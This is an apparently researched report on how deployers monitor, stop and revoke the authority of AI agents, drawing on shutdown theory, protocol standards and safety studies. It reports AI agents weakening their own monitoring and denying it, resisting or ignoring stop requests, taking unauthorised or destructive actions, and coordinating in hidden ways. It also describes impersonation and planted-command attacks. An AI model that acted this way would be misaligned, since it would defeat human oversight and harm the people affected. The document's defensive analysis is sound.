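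The software company can reduce the overlap by using a model from a different developer and by showing the monitor only the user's request and the proposed action. But without the web pages, the monitor loses context it might need to identify why the action is wrong. Models from different developers may also be less independent than they appear, since many companies train on similar data, and the 2025 AI Agent Index found that nearly all agents rely on three families of models.

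The agent must also be unable to change the monitor's settings. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one of them then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The monitor's operators should therefore investigate any gap in its records.

AISI paused its riskiest tests after agents took unauthorised action against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. Before resuming them, it added real-time monitoring, tightened limits on internet access and reviewed how it designs the tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in the institute's testing, many of the properties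 that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A deployer that moves its agent to a newer model should therefore retest its monitor, which may catch less than before.

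## Stopping an agent: pause, shutdown and fallback

A monitor's warning is useful only if someone can act on it while the agent is still running. Under the ten principles from the 2026 international meeting, an agent is interruptible if people can safely pause, redirect and stop it and reverse its actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. Under the same principles, companies that build agents should also provide milder measures, such as throttling, which only slows the agent down.

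| Measure | In the meeting example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The agent may send only one email every ten minutes | The scaffold |
| Pause | The scaffold holds the next action and keeps the record, so the agent can continue later | The scaffold |
| Redirect | The office manager tells the agent to find a cheaper hotel but keep the guest list | The scaffold, and whether the model follows the new instruction |
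| Stop | The scaffold no longer runs the model | The scaffold, or the machine under it |
| Reverse | Someone cancels the rooms and asks for the deposit back | The hotel and the bank |

The software company can throttle, pause or stop the agent on its own, but reversing the agent's actions depends on other companies. The practical way to keep its work reversible is therefore to favour actions that those companies will undo, such as booking a room with free cancellation. Even a pause can cost money, for example if the office manager pauses the agent on Tuesday and returns to it on Thursday, after the hotel's deadline for free cancellation has passed.

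### How stopping differs from revocation and corrigibility

A stop ends the agent's activity but leaves its authority in place. If the software company shuts down the meeting agent on Monday, the token for the hotel deposit stays valid until Friday, and anyone with a usable copy could still spend the money. If the company only revokes the token, the bank will refuse it, but the agent keeps running and may try a card number it finds in the office manager's mailbox. After a hijacking, the company needs to both stop the agent and revoke the token.

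Corrigibility is a disposition of the agent itself. Soares and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015 with four conditions, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as the system changes.

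An agent can be interruptible without being corrigible. If it runs on a machine it cannot control, people can switch it off whether or not it is willing to stop. An agent can also be willing to stop but not interruptible, for example if it works through the night and the office manager has no way to reach it.

### Halted after two invitations

Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that someone turns off after it has sent only two of the invitations to a five-person meeting. Suppose the agent has also reserved five rooms and paid a non-refundable deposit of 420 euros. The firm can cancel the rooms without further charge until Wednesday. A sub-agent has found flights but not bought them.

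If the software company simply ends the program, two people think there is a meeting, three have never heard of it, and the hotel expects five guests. The office manager may not know any of this unless she reads the log, and she could easily miss the Wednesday deadline.

The remedy that Shavit and colleagues propose is a fallback prepared in advance, such as a script that tells the two invitees that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not take place. Since the script is ready before anything goes wrong, it also helps if the agent crashes or loses its internet connection. For the meeting, a fuller version might work like this:

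1. Before each action, the software company's program records what would undo it or limit the damage. For an invitation, this is a short notice to the recipient. For the rooms, it is a cancellation before Wednesday. For the deposit, it is only a request for a refund, which the hotel may decline.
2. After each action, the program updates the list from the service's reply. The list now names two invitees, one hotel and one payment.
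3. When the office manager presses stop, the program blocks all new actions and looks for requests that have had no reply. If the deposit is among them, it asks the bank whether the payment went through. Sending the request again could pay the hotel twice.
4. The program sends the two notices. It asks the office manager whether to keep the rooms, because she may want to finish the job herself.
5. It ends the agent's process, keeps the log, and gives her a list of what the agent finished, what it left undone and what remains uncertain.

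The agent should not run this procedure, since it has just stopped and may be the reason for the stop. The software company's program can run it with a separate credential that allows one fixed message to the people on the list. Without that credential, the firm would have to either withdraw the agent's email access at once, so that nobody got a notice, or leave the access in place and risk a hijacked agent sending more messages. The agent should not write the notice either, because an attacker could plant a message in the notice that would go out after everyone thought the danger was over.

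No fallback can undo invitations that people have already read. One of the invitees may already have bought a train ticket, and the hotel may keep the 420 euros. The agent could keep all five invitations as drafts until the rooms and dates are certain, then send them together. This would help more than an apology, because a stop would be much less likely to fall between the second and third invitations.

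Shavit and colleagues expect fallbacks to become harder to maintain as tasks grow more complex, and some may need a second agent to carry them out. For instance, if the directors were already travelling when the first agent stopped, somebody would have to rebook their connections. The second agent would need its own limits and off switch, and it might repeat the original mistake if it ran on the same model.

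They also ask whether users should be responsible for approving only actions that have a fallback. That seems a good rule for the invitations. Applied strictly, it would forbid the deposit, so a more workable version would let the office manager approve a payment if the prompt includes a warning that it is irreversible.

### Cutting the power and winding down

Engineers faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. An international standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes an immediate removal of power (category 0) from a controlled stop after which the power is removed (category 1). *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares several industries that need this distinction. An escalator can come to a gentle "glide stop" when there is no emergency, but its emergency button stops it at once and may throw riders off balance. Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a set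 order, because the running plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and a sudden halt can cause the release they wanted to prevent.

An immediate stop is right for an agent that is sending private files to a stranger, because another second of leaking would do more damage than an unfinished booking. A controlled stop is better for an agent that has only misunderstood the booking dates. One way agents are easier to stop than chemical plants is that the scaffold can block the agent's next action immediately while a separate program cleans up the unfinished work. The firm therefore seldom has to let a dangerous agent keep running to get an orderly ending.

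Shutting an agent down is not a safe fallback if its continuous activity is keeping something safe. Shavit and colleagues mention a malfunctioning agent that is still helping in a life-threatening emergency, where shutting it down could do more harm than good. Such an agent needs a replacement that is ready to take over, as a hospital needs a generator before it can safely disconnect its main power supply.

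The EU's AI Act requires a stop procedure that halts a high-risk system "in a safe state", but Perez points out that such laws rarely define a safe state. For the meeting agent, a usable definition might be that it can take no new action, the firm knows whether each payment went through, anyone relying on an invitation knows the meeting is in doubt, and a named person has a list of what is unresolved. A tester could check all four conditions by stopping the agent at random points in a trial run.

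### Stopping the sub-agents

Shutting down the main agent does not automatically stop a sub-agent, such as one looking for flights. *Human Control* (2023) defines shutdown mathematically and counts a system as shut down only when its sub-agents have shut down too. This definition separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, so an agent could comply with a request and still leave part of the system running.

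The order matters here as well. If the software company stops the sub-agent first, the main agent may treat its disappearance as a fault and start another. The scaffold should therefore block new sub-agents, then stop the main agent, and then stop the existing sub-agents. It can do this only if it has a complete list of sub-agents, so agents must not be able to start them outside the scaffold, for example by renting a server.

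A useful precaution is to give each sub-agent permission to run for only a few minutes at a time. Suppose each sub-agent in a chain of *d* has to renew its permission every *τ* minutes with the agent that started it. After the main agent stops, the last sub-agent could run for up to *d* × *τ* minutes, because each sub-agent may renew the next one's permission just before its own expires. With three sub-agents and five-minute permissions, that is 15 minutes. If they all renew directly with the scaffold, the limit is five minutes however long the chain is. The drawback is that a short network failure may stop sub-agents that were working properly.

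A main agent's willingness to stop does not necessarily carry over to the agents it creates. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a method that compensates an AI system for being shut down, so that it loses nothing by stopping. The method does not give the system a reason to make its sub-agents equally willing to stop. The main agent could also create a sub-agent that doesn't stop through carelessness, if it passes on "find five economy flights" but leaves out the instruction to stop when asked. If the travel company's agent is doing the booking, the software company can only ask the travel company to cancel, because the work continues on machines the software company does not control.

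### Why the switch belongs outside the agent

Instructing an agent to stop when asked is worthwhile, but it only works if the agent complies. Perez points out that a model's output, including any argument against its own shutdown, has no effect until the program around the model acts on it. People can therefore halt the agent by intervening in that program, whatever the model writes.

Conversely, an agent can say it will stop and then keep going. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents access to email, files and the chat service Discord, and let researchers try to cause trouble. One researcher, angry that an agent called Ash had named him in a public post, pressed it to leave the server. Ash agreed and announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. But it replied each time somebody new addressed it, because it had no tool for muting messages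 or halting its own processing.

For the meeting agent, the switch should be part of the software company's scaffold or the system beneath it. The agent must not have permission to change the switch, restart its own process or start a copy elsewhere. A common mistake would be to put the stop program on the computer that the agent administers. Even without trying to avoid shutdown, the agent might disable the program while removing unfamiliar software.

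An outside switch cannot stop a copy of the agent on a machine that no responsible party controls. Shavit and colleagues also warn that people may come to depend on an agent so heavily that stopping it is too disruptive, much as shutting off the electricity grid would cause severe disruption. For example, a firm that has dismissed everyone who knew how to book travel would have a strong reason not to shut down the agent that replaced them, even if the switch worked.

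### The Off-Switch Game

Outside controls are easier to maintain if the agent has no reason to work around them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have such a reason. In its model, a robot has the goal of doing whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, which bypasses the person's off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and wait for the person to let it continue or switch it off.

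Suppose that the robot thinks an action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. The value of each choice is then:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 10 | −20 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 10 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
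| Defer to a judge who errs at rate *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −20*e* | 9 − 11*e* |

The robot gains 2 by deferring to a perfectly rational person, who will block the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to such a person, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could either help or harm. The off switch is valuable to the robot because it can learn something about what the person wants from a press. If the presses were random, the robot would learn nothing from them and the gain would disappear.

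People make mistakes, however. In the example, deferring is better than acting only if 9 − 11*e* > 7, so *e* must be below 2/11, or about 0.18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a good idea of what it should do and the child does not, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

The threshold depends heavily on how confident the robot is. If it estimates the chance of harm at only 1%, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. The robot then does better by ignoring the person if she errs in more than about 2% of cases. But its confidence may be misplaced, and it would then resist correction when it needs to be corrected.

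The experiments on human approval suggest that reviewers' real error rates could affect how much an agent gains by deferring. With the payoffs above and the approval rates that Hossain and colleagues measured among reviewers with a full log, deferring is worth about 7.2, barely more than the 7 from acting alone. The payoffs are invented, so the comparison is only illustrative, but it shows that better approval prompts could give an agent more reason to defer as well as catch more mistakes.

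A designer could make the robot less confident, but it would then be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, exaggerating the robot's uncertainty increased its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. An agent that asks about everything also rushes its reviewer, who then makes more mistakes, which weakens the case for asking her.

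The model covers a single decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and decide for itself. A meeting agent that can search the office manager's email, for example, has many other sources.

### Learning from interruptions, and Thornley's theorems

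In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong studied how repeated interruptions affect what an AI system learns when it is trained with rewards. For example, if a warehouse robot earns a reward for each box it sorts and people often stop it near the loading door, it may learn to avoid the door or the people. According to Perez, Orseau and Armstrong found that such a learner can come to seek interruptions as well as avoid them, and that only some learning methods are safely interruptible. Certain "off-policy" methods, which estimate the value of the best available action rather than the action the learner was made to take, can learn the best behaviour as if nobody had interfered, provided there are some limits on how often the interruptions occur.

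Elliott Thornley (2024) asked what an agent with consistent preferences would do about a shutdown button. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) states the problem in much the same way.

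An agent that maximises expected value illustrates Thornley's first theorem. Let *u* be the value it places on staying on and *p* the value it places on being shut down. If the agent leaves the shutdown button alone, someone will press it with probability *g*. By interfering, the agent can reduce that probability to *f*, for a gain of (*g* − *f*)(*u* − *p*). With *u* = 10, *p* = 4, *g* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, the gain is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. If *p* were greater than *u*, the agent would gain by getting someone to press the button instead. It has no incentive either way only if *u* and *p* are equal.

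The theorem does not assume that the agent maximises expected value. Thorstad presents it as resting on six conditions. Five are familiar requirements of consistent choice, for example, that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what happens as a result of interfering with the button, not about whether it has interfered. According to Perez, Thornley's other theorems show that patience and the ability to tell better options from worse ones, which make an agent useful, can also strengthen its incentive to interfere.

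Thorstad does not dispute the proof but doubts that it applies once someone has asked the agent to stop. A request is evidence that continuing may be harmful, so an agent that cares about the consequences should value shutdown more highly after receiving one. And an agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent between obeying and defying them, so the sixth condition fails. This reply is strong when the agent already has reasonably good aims and receives a clear request, but weaker when the agent interferes before anyone has asked, for example by omitting from its report the mistake that would have prompted the request.

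Researchers have tried to build agents to which the theorem does not apply. Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad reviews, trained agents in simple grid games to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two moves, but the agent can press a button to add three more and collect both coins instead of one. An agent trained this way would choose the short game about half the time and leave a coin behind. The loss grows with the value of what the longer game offers. A meeting agent with this trait would have no reason to avoid a stop by stalling, but it might also fail to wait until morning for a hotel's much better offer.

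Another approach gives the stop command strict priority over everything else. An ordinary penalty for disobedience can't do this, because if disobeying loses the agent 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 outweighs it. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward from the task. Shavit and colleagues had already suggested that designers make graceful shutdown a primary goal, above whatever the user asks for. But an agent that always obeys has a greater need for a good fallback, because it will stop no matter how much work it leaves unfinished.

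### How much of this applies to language models

A language-model agent has no payoff table to inspect, and nobody has shown that its choices fit Thornley's six conditions. The Off-Switch Game is equally hard to apply directly, because telling a model to "defer to the user when uncertain" does not establish that its uncertainty is accurate or that it treats the user's objections as evidence.

Orseau and Armstrong's result is relevant mainly to training. The model in the meeting agent does not normally learn from each interruption as it works, but its developer might later train a new version on records of past tasks. If the developer scored every interrupted task as a failure, the new version could learn to avoid interruptions. The developer could easily reduce this risk by leaving those records out or rewarding a clean stop.

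Language models also apply lessons from one situation to another. Thorstad uses this against another theoretical argument for shutdown resistance, by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), who treat every set of goals consistent with good behaviour in training as equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal one kind of animal will probably not steal another, and may likewise honour a stop request in an unfamiliar setting. This is plausible, but a safety mechanism needs a stronger guarantee. Several research groups have observed language models resisting shutdown in tests, mostly in artificial situations. The theory is therefore most useful for identifying incentives that developers should avoid creating, and it gives deployers no reason to remove the external off switch.

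### Stop commands from strangers

An agent can also be too ready to stop. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, someone other than Ash's owner changed his Discord display name to "Chris", the owner's name. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user number had not changed and refused his requests. The impostor then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions and accepted him as the owner because of his name and tone.

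According to the published summary, Ash complied with an impostor's request to shut down the system, though the screenshot shows it only preparing to do so. Ash also deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the impostor administrative access. In another test, an outsider edited a document Ash consulted for its rules, and Ash then tried to shut down other agents. Stop commands between agents therefore need authentication too.

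Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, measured both kinds of failure in seven models. They took records of agents at work, inserted a stop request partway through, and looked at what the model did next. In the main tests, the model could ask a separate program to check whether a trusted operator had signed the request. In others, it received only plain text. They also hid a stop request inside files and data that the agent read during its task, where the correct response was to carry on. On a set of command-line tasks, the results were:

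| Model | Disobeyed a signed request it could check | Disobeyed a request in plain text | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

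Models that readily obeyed plain-text stop requests were often easy for an outsider to stop. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of these requests, which is defensible because it had no way to tell who had sent them. It obeyed every request it could check and was fooled by only one planted request.

Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents that cannot check a request trade one failure for the other. Their results support this, but the researchers did not repeat the planted requests with the signature check available, so they did not measure how many wrongful stops the check would prevent. In the signed tests, they also told the models that a trusted operator existed, which may account for some of the improvement.

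When Biyani and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from real software developers, the models disobeyed only 1.4% of signed requests, but in about 61% of those failures the model had already confirmed that the signature was valid. Some models disobeyed in order to submit work that was nearly finished. In another set of tasks, Kimi K3 received a warning that its budget was almost spent, along with an order to stop, and planned to apply its fix quickly before the money ran out.

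The meeting agent can avoid much of this if its model does not have to judge stop requests. The office manager would log in to the software company's website and press a button that acts directly on the scaffold. The words "stop immediately" in an email or on a hotel's web page would not count as a stop command. If a message seemed to come from her but arrived by an unusual route, the scaffold could pause the agent and ask her through her normal account.

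The more harm a false command could do, the more proof the software company should demand. Anyone may press an escalator's emergency button because stopping it is generally safe, and a short pause in booking travel is also fairly harmless. Erasing the agent's memory or changing its owner is far more serious. Ash's real owner could have restarted Ash if it had only been stopped, but he could not recover deleted files without a backup. Stopping and erasing should therefore be separate commands, with a stricter check for erasing. The firm also needs a second way to pause the agent, perhaps through a colleague's account, in case the office manager cannot log in.

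## Withdrawing an agent's authority across many services

Pressing stop halts the software company's copy of the meeting agent, but parts of the task may already be running elsewhere and don't need that copy to continue. Suppose the office manager learns on Monday afternoon that a web page has hijacked the agent, and the software company ends its process within a second. Three invitations are still queued at the mail provider to go out the next morning. The hotel holds a reservation that becomes a paid booking on Wednesday unless somebody cancels it. A scheduled job at the travel company checks fares every hour and buys when the price drops. The sub-agent has its own token, derived from the main agent's.

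*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger case from OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another used a shared software repository as a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. This removed the messages but left agents able to build another board, and newly started agents did so within two days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 then joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

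To end a task like this, somebody has to revoke the agent's authority and then deal with whatever the services accepted earlier.

### What each signal proves

A company that has just stopped an agent may receive several reassuring signals, each of which covers less than it seems to. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out what each one establishes and what it leaves open. Applied to the meeting, their list looks roughly like this:

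| Signal | What it establishes | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged | The travel company's agent received the request and may have tried to stop | The agent, or a job it started earlier, buys the tickets |
| Process ended | One program is no longer running | The mail provider sends the queued invitations |
| Token revoked | The issuer no longer honours that token | A service that does not ask the issuer accepts it, or a token derived from it still works |
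| Delegation withdrawn | The right agents have lost their permission | A request that one of them sent earlier takes effect |
| One provider clear | That provider has no unfinished work from the agent | A message from another provider arrives and starts some |

The last row is easy to overlook. The travel company might check its outgoing queue just before it sends a booking request to the airline, and the airline might check its incoming queue just before the request arrives. Both would truthfully report nothing outstanding, but the firm would still get the tickets.

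The two main agent standards guarantee little about cancellation. When a tool will take a long time to finish, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can return a task number, which the agent's program uses to check progress or request cancellation. Under MCP's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge a cancellation request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task can still complete afterwards, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out.

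The same rules let the agent's program delete its record of the task as soon as it has sent the request, without checking what happened. The server may also discard its own record after a set time. Deleting these records saves storage but makes it harder to find out later whether the hotel took the deposit. A deployer should therefore keep checking the task's status until it reaches a final state, and then save the result.

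A2A also lets one agent ask another to cancel a task, but doesn't guarantee success. Zhan and colleagues compared seven protocols and frameworks and found that A2A has no command to cancel everything, so an operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them individually. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the A2A cancel call, says only that the caller should expect no more updates about the task. The software company therefore couldn't treat a lack of updates as evidence that the travel company's agent had stopped, because it would also hear nothing if the agent were still buying tickets.

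These loose rules are defensible because a bank cannot honestly promise to stop a payment it has already sent, and a standard that required such promises would lead to false ones. But it is a mistake to treat an acknowledgement as proof that the work has ended.

### Frameworks that keep acting after a stop

A stop command can fail to stop everything, even inside one company's own program. Many deployers build agents on a framework, which is ready-made software with controls for cancelling a run, limiting its time and pausing it for approval. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The test programs were small and used no language model, so that the results depended only on the framework. Each performed a harmless action and recorded whether it happened after the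 stop.

In all six frameworks, at least one kind of tool could still act after the program had received the cancellation. This usually happens because the tool runs in a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. The framework stops waiting for the tool, but the tool keeps running until it finishes. Tools written so that Python could interrupt them stopped properly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them.

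In three frameworks, the program received a timeout error when the time limit expired, but the action still happened. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had taken effect. OpenAI's kit did not allow a time limit on a tool it could not interrupt, which is sensible because the programmer learns about the problem before anyone relies on the limit.

Five of the frameworks can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, if the agent requested two actions at once, one could go ahead while the person was still deciding about the other. Khan then connected four language models to LangGraph, and an action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. These runs tested approval pauses, not cancellation, and Khan had chosen three tasks that tend to produce simultaneous requests. On a standard set of customer-service tasks, the models mostly took consequential actions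 one at a time, so the problem is probably much rarer in ordinary use.

The tests with small programs show that these failures can happen, but not how often. Khan also found 13 public bug reports of similar failures, two of them about cancellation. In one, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout. Zhan and colleagues reported in November that a newer version of OpenAI's kit than the one Khan tested still did not stop some tools on cancellation, and that CrewAI had no cancel command.

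Tools can be written to detect a cancellation. Khan ran the same slow action twice on Temporal, a system for running long tasks reliably. When the action regularly reported its progress to Temporal, it received the cancellation and had no effect. Without those reports, the action went ahead even after the program had received the cancellation.

Khan's more general remedy is to route every action through a separate program, or gate, that refuses anything arriving after a stop. With this gate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. In another test, it added about a millisecond to each action that changed something. The gate works only if no tool can reach the outside world by another route, and it cannot recall a request it has already let through.

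Stopping an agent can also leave it with a false account of events. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists five guarantees that a stop should give within one program. Three have passed tests: no new tool starts, open approval requests close, and sub-agents stop. The other two, that the model later receives only true information about the stop and that the program exits properly, are still unresolved. In one fault, a stop closed an approval request, and the program reported it to the model as "denied, do not retry". If this happened to the meeting agent, it might conclude on resuming that the office manager had rejected the hotel.

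### How long a revoked token keeps working

Many services check a token's signature and expiry time themselves instead of asking the issuer whether the token is still valid. This is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but it means they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

Suppose the agent's token for sending email lasts 60 minutes and the office manager revokes it at minute 10. A copy of the agent is still running and sends two emails a minute. The token has 50 minutes left, so the copy can send another 50 × 2 = 100 emails. If tokens lasted only 5 minutes, it could send at most 5 × 2 = 10.

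This assumes that the issuer learns of the withdrawal immediately. If the news is delayed, the issuer may renew the token in the meantime. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a proposal for revoking agents' authority, suggests allowing for up to *v* × (*T* + *δ*) further calls, where *v* is the number of calls per minute, *T* is the token's lifetime and *δ* is the delay before the news arrives. At two calls per minute, with five-minute tokens and a one-minute delay, the agent could make 2 × (5 + 1) = 12 further calls.

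The number of calls is only a rough guide to the harm, since a single call can pay a fraudulent hotel. A hijacked agent could also speed up to 200 calls a minute and send 1,000 emails instead of 10. A short credential lifetime therefore works best alongside limits on spending and on the number of requests, which the service can enforce however fast the agent works.

Short lifetimes also increase traffic and make the system more fragile. A service can avoid the window by checking the token with the issuer at every call (introspection), but this adds even more traffic. The table compares the options for one agent using one service. It assumes that the agent renews a token only when it expires and that different agents' tokens expire at evenly spread times.

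| Method | Emails after revocation at minute 10 | Requests to the issuer per hour | If the issuer is offline for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 100 | 1 | About one agent in six loses access |
| 5-minute token | Up to 10 | 12 | Every agent loses access |
| Introspection at every call | None, once the issuer knows | 120 | Every agent loses access at once |
| 60-minute token with a revocation signal that takes ten seconds | At most 1, or 100 if the signal is lost | 1 | About one agent in six loses access, and revocation signals may not go out |

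A firm with 200 agents, each using four services, would have to renew tokens 9,600 times an hour if they lasted five minutes, compared with 800 times if they lasted an hour. The bigger problem is probably the risk of an outage. If the service that renews tokens failed, all 200 agents could lose access within five minutes, and those partway through a task would leave it half-finished, just as if someone had stopped them abruptly.

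The last row of the table describes a shared revocation signal. When the issuer revokes a token, it notifies every service that might accept the token, and each service adds it to a list of tokens to refuse. The service can remove the entry once the token would have expired anyway. The OpenID Foundation has published standards for sharing such security events between companies.

A signal helps only if the service has signed up to receive it and can match it to the right token. The service must also check who sent the signal, or an attacker could shut down other people's agents by sending false signals. Combining signals with tokens that expire after five minutes is a reasonable choice for email and payments, because the expiry still limits the damage if a signal gets lost.

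Even instant revocation does not cancel everything already done with a token. Zhu and Wang point out that the token may have already created another token, started a long-running job or authorised a payment that the service will complete without checking the token again. The hotel reservation that turns into a booking on Wednesday is an example.

### Deciding who should lose access

Revoking everything downstream of the agent can cut off people who have nothing to do with the problem. Zhu and Wang illustrate this with a remote worker that serves two principals, or parties whose authority it can use. In the meeting example, the worker could be the travel company's booking agent, working for both the firm and another customer.

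The firm's task has left a message in the booking agent's queue and a reservation with the airline. The firm cancels the task, revokes its token and confirms that its own agent has exited, but the booking agent can still read the message and turn the reservation into tickets. If the firm's revocation shut down the booking agent, the other customer would lose bookings it still wants. But if nobody intervened, the booking agent might complete the firm's purchase under the other customer's permission, which Zhu and Wang call laundering the firm's authority.

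Liu and colleagues define who should lose access. They represent each delegation as an arrow from the party that grants authority to the agent that receives it. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as the office manager. Let reach(*G*) be the set of agents with such a path in the graph *G*. If somebody withdraws the delegation *e*, the agents that should lose their authority are

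reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

that is, those that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it.

Suppose the firm's agent and the other customer's agent both delegate to the booking agent, which delegates to a payment agent. If the firm withdraws its delegation, the booking and payment agents still have authority that traces back to the other customer, so neither should lose it. A simple cascade, which revokes everything below the withdrawn delegation, would wrongly cut off both. If the firm were the only customer, both should lose their authority. But if another company ran the payment agent, a cascade limited to the travel company's own records would not revoke that agent's authority.

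If both customers withdraw at once and a program checks each withdrawal separately, it revokes nothing, because the other customer's path is still intact in each check. The program has to remove both arrows before it recalculates. Liu and colleagues found that separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases in randomly generated graphs. This could easily matter during an incident, when a company may be withdrawing many permissions together.

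Liu and colleagues also replayed 1,960 withdrawals from workflows they had run on LangGraph. In 320 of these, an agent had a second valid source of authority. VERA's rule preserved that agent every time, and the simple cascade revoked it every time. This contrast follows directly from how the two rules work, so a more useful measurement is how often agents have more than one source of authority. At least one agent did in 13 of the 25 workflow set-ups, but the researchers designed these set-ups themselves, so the figure does not show how common this is in business.

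VERA assumes that any one source of authority is enough, so a payment that needs the consent of two directors would require a different rule. The proposal also does not specify how news of a withdrawal reaches each service, or account for requests that an agent sent before losing its authority.

Zhan and colleagues measured the harm from blocking too few or too many agent actions. In their smart-home test, a planning agent produced a faulty schedule, and an assistant read it before anyone raised an alert. Blocking only the faulty schedule at its source let through 13 wrong lamp commands per run. Blocking all device commands prevented these but also disabled an automation agent that had never read the schedule. Their system, Airlock, records what each agent has read and blocks only the actions that depend on the faulty material. It stopped all the wrong lamp commands and let through all ten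 commands from the automation agent.

Airlock did much worse in a stress test with 63 agents. Its central log fell tens of seconds behind events, and only 1 of 22 runs was free of wrong actions after the alert. Tracing which agents have read what is useful for limiting the scope of a shutdown, but the tracing has to run faster than the agents act.

### Retiring an authority step by step

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for establishing quiescence, the state in which a withdrawn authority can cause no further effect at any covered service. It starts from the root authority, the original grant from which the agent's other permissions derive. For the meeting, this is the office manager's grant to the agent. In simplified form, the protocol works like this:

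1. **Retire the root authority.** A permanent ledger gives each grant a version number. The software company marks the office manager's grant, say version 7, as retired. From then on, nobody can issue, extend or pass on authority under version 7. The same entry fixes the list of services to cover and the list of messages already sent between them.
2. **Find what depends on it.** The software company and the services look for every token, task, queued message, scheduled job and reservation that relies on version 7.
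3. **Install a barrier at each service.** From a recorded moment, the service refuses every new action under version 7. It must check at the last point where it can still refuse, for example just before the bank commits to a payment.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message between services has a unique number. For each one, the services must show that a covered service accepted it, that a barrier stopped it or that it expired. Comparing totals is not enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.
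5. **Separate the shared work.** The booking agent may continue an operation only if the other customer's current authority is enough on its own. It must switch to that authority in a single step, without enlarging the operation. If the operation needed both customers' consent, it cannot continue on this basis.
6. **Combine the evidence.** Each service signs a report, and a separate program checks the reports against the original lists.

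The barriers cannot all take effect at the same instant. If the bank accepts the hotel deposit after the software company retires the grant but before the bank's barrier is in place, the payment stands. The bank must then list the payment in its report and show that it cannot lead to any further payment.

The checking program returns one of three results. "Quiescent" means every service has reported, every barrier is in place and every message is accounted for. "Not quiescent" means somebody has found live work, such as an airline booking that could still go through. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory, perhaps because the hotel has not replied. The program never returns "quiescent" just because the firm has waited a long time without news.

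A "quiescent" result means that the office manager's retired grant can cause nothing new at the listed services. The agent's earlier work may still stand, and some programs may still be running. For example, the hotel may keep a deposit that it received before the barrier, and the booking agent may still be working for the other customer.

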